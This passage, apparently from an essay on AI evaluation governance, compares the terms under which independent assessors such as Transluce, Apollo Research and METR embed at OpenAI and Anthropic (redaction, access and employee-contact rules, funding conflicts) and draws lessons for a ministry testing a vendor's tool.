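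OpenAI's terms do something like this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the lab's unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

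In other respects these terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

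Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), include a rule that any institution could copy. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That would rule out the most blatant softening of findings, although a company can usually find another reason to call something confidential.

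Another of Apollo Research's terms would be a bad one for a ministry to copy. Assessors can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if the assessors are contacted by an employee who is not on an approved list, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A clerk who thinks a tool the minister favours is useless is unlikely to tell assessors so if management hears about the conversation first.

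Critics told NPR that these conditions fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. They also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

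Some of METR's reporting practices need no special access. When Anthropic planned changes to a risk report that METR had already reviewed, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews with a list of the differences, so readers could see whether contact with the company had softened the verdict. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI developers, opens with a short statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. An internal evaluator could open a summary for a minister with a similar statement, but would have to leave it out if a superior had moved the worst finding to an annex.

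A ministry has less reason to redact than an AI developer, since it has no rivals to copy its claims process. It will still need to protect personal data and perhaps the vendor's secrets. It could improve on both companies' terms by letting someone other than the sponsor, such as its information officer or a judge, decide what is confidential.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially, but it is paying the consultancy Accenture for similar work because no pooled or government fund exists yet. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it useful experience but also an interest in AI's reputation. A ministry that hires a consultancy to test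 a tool should check whether it also hopes to win the contract to install the tool.
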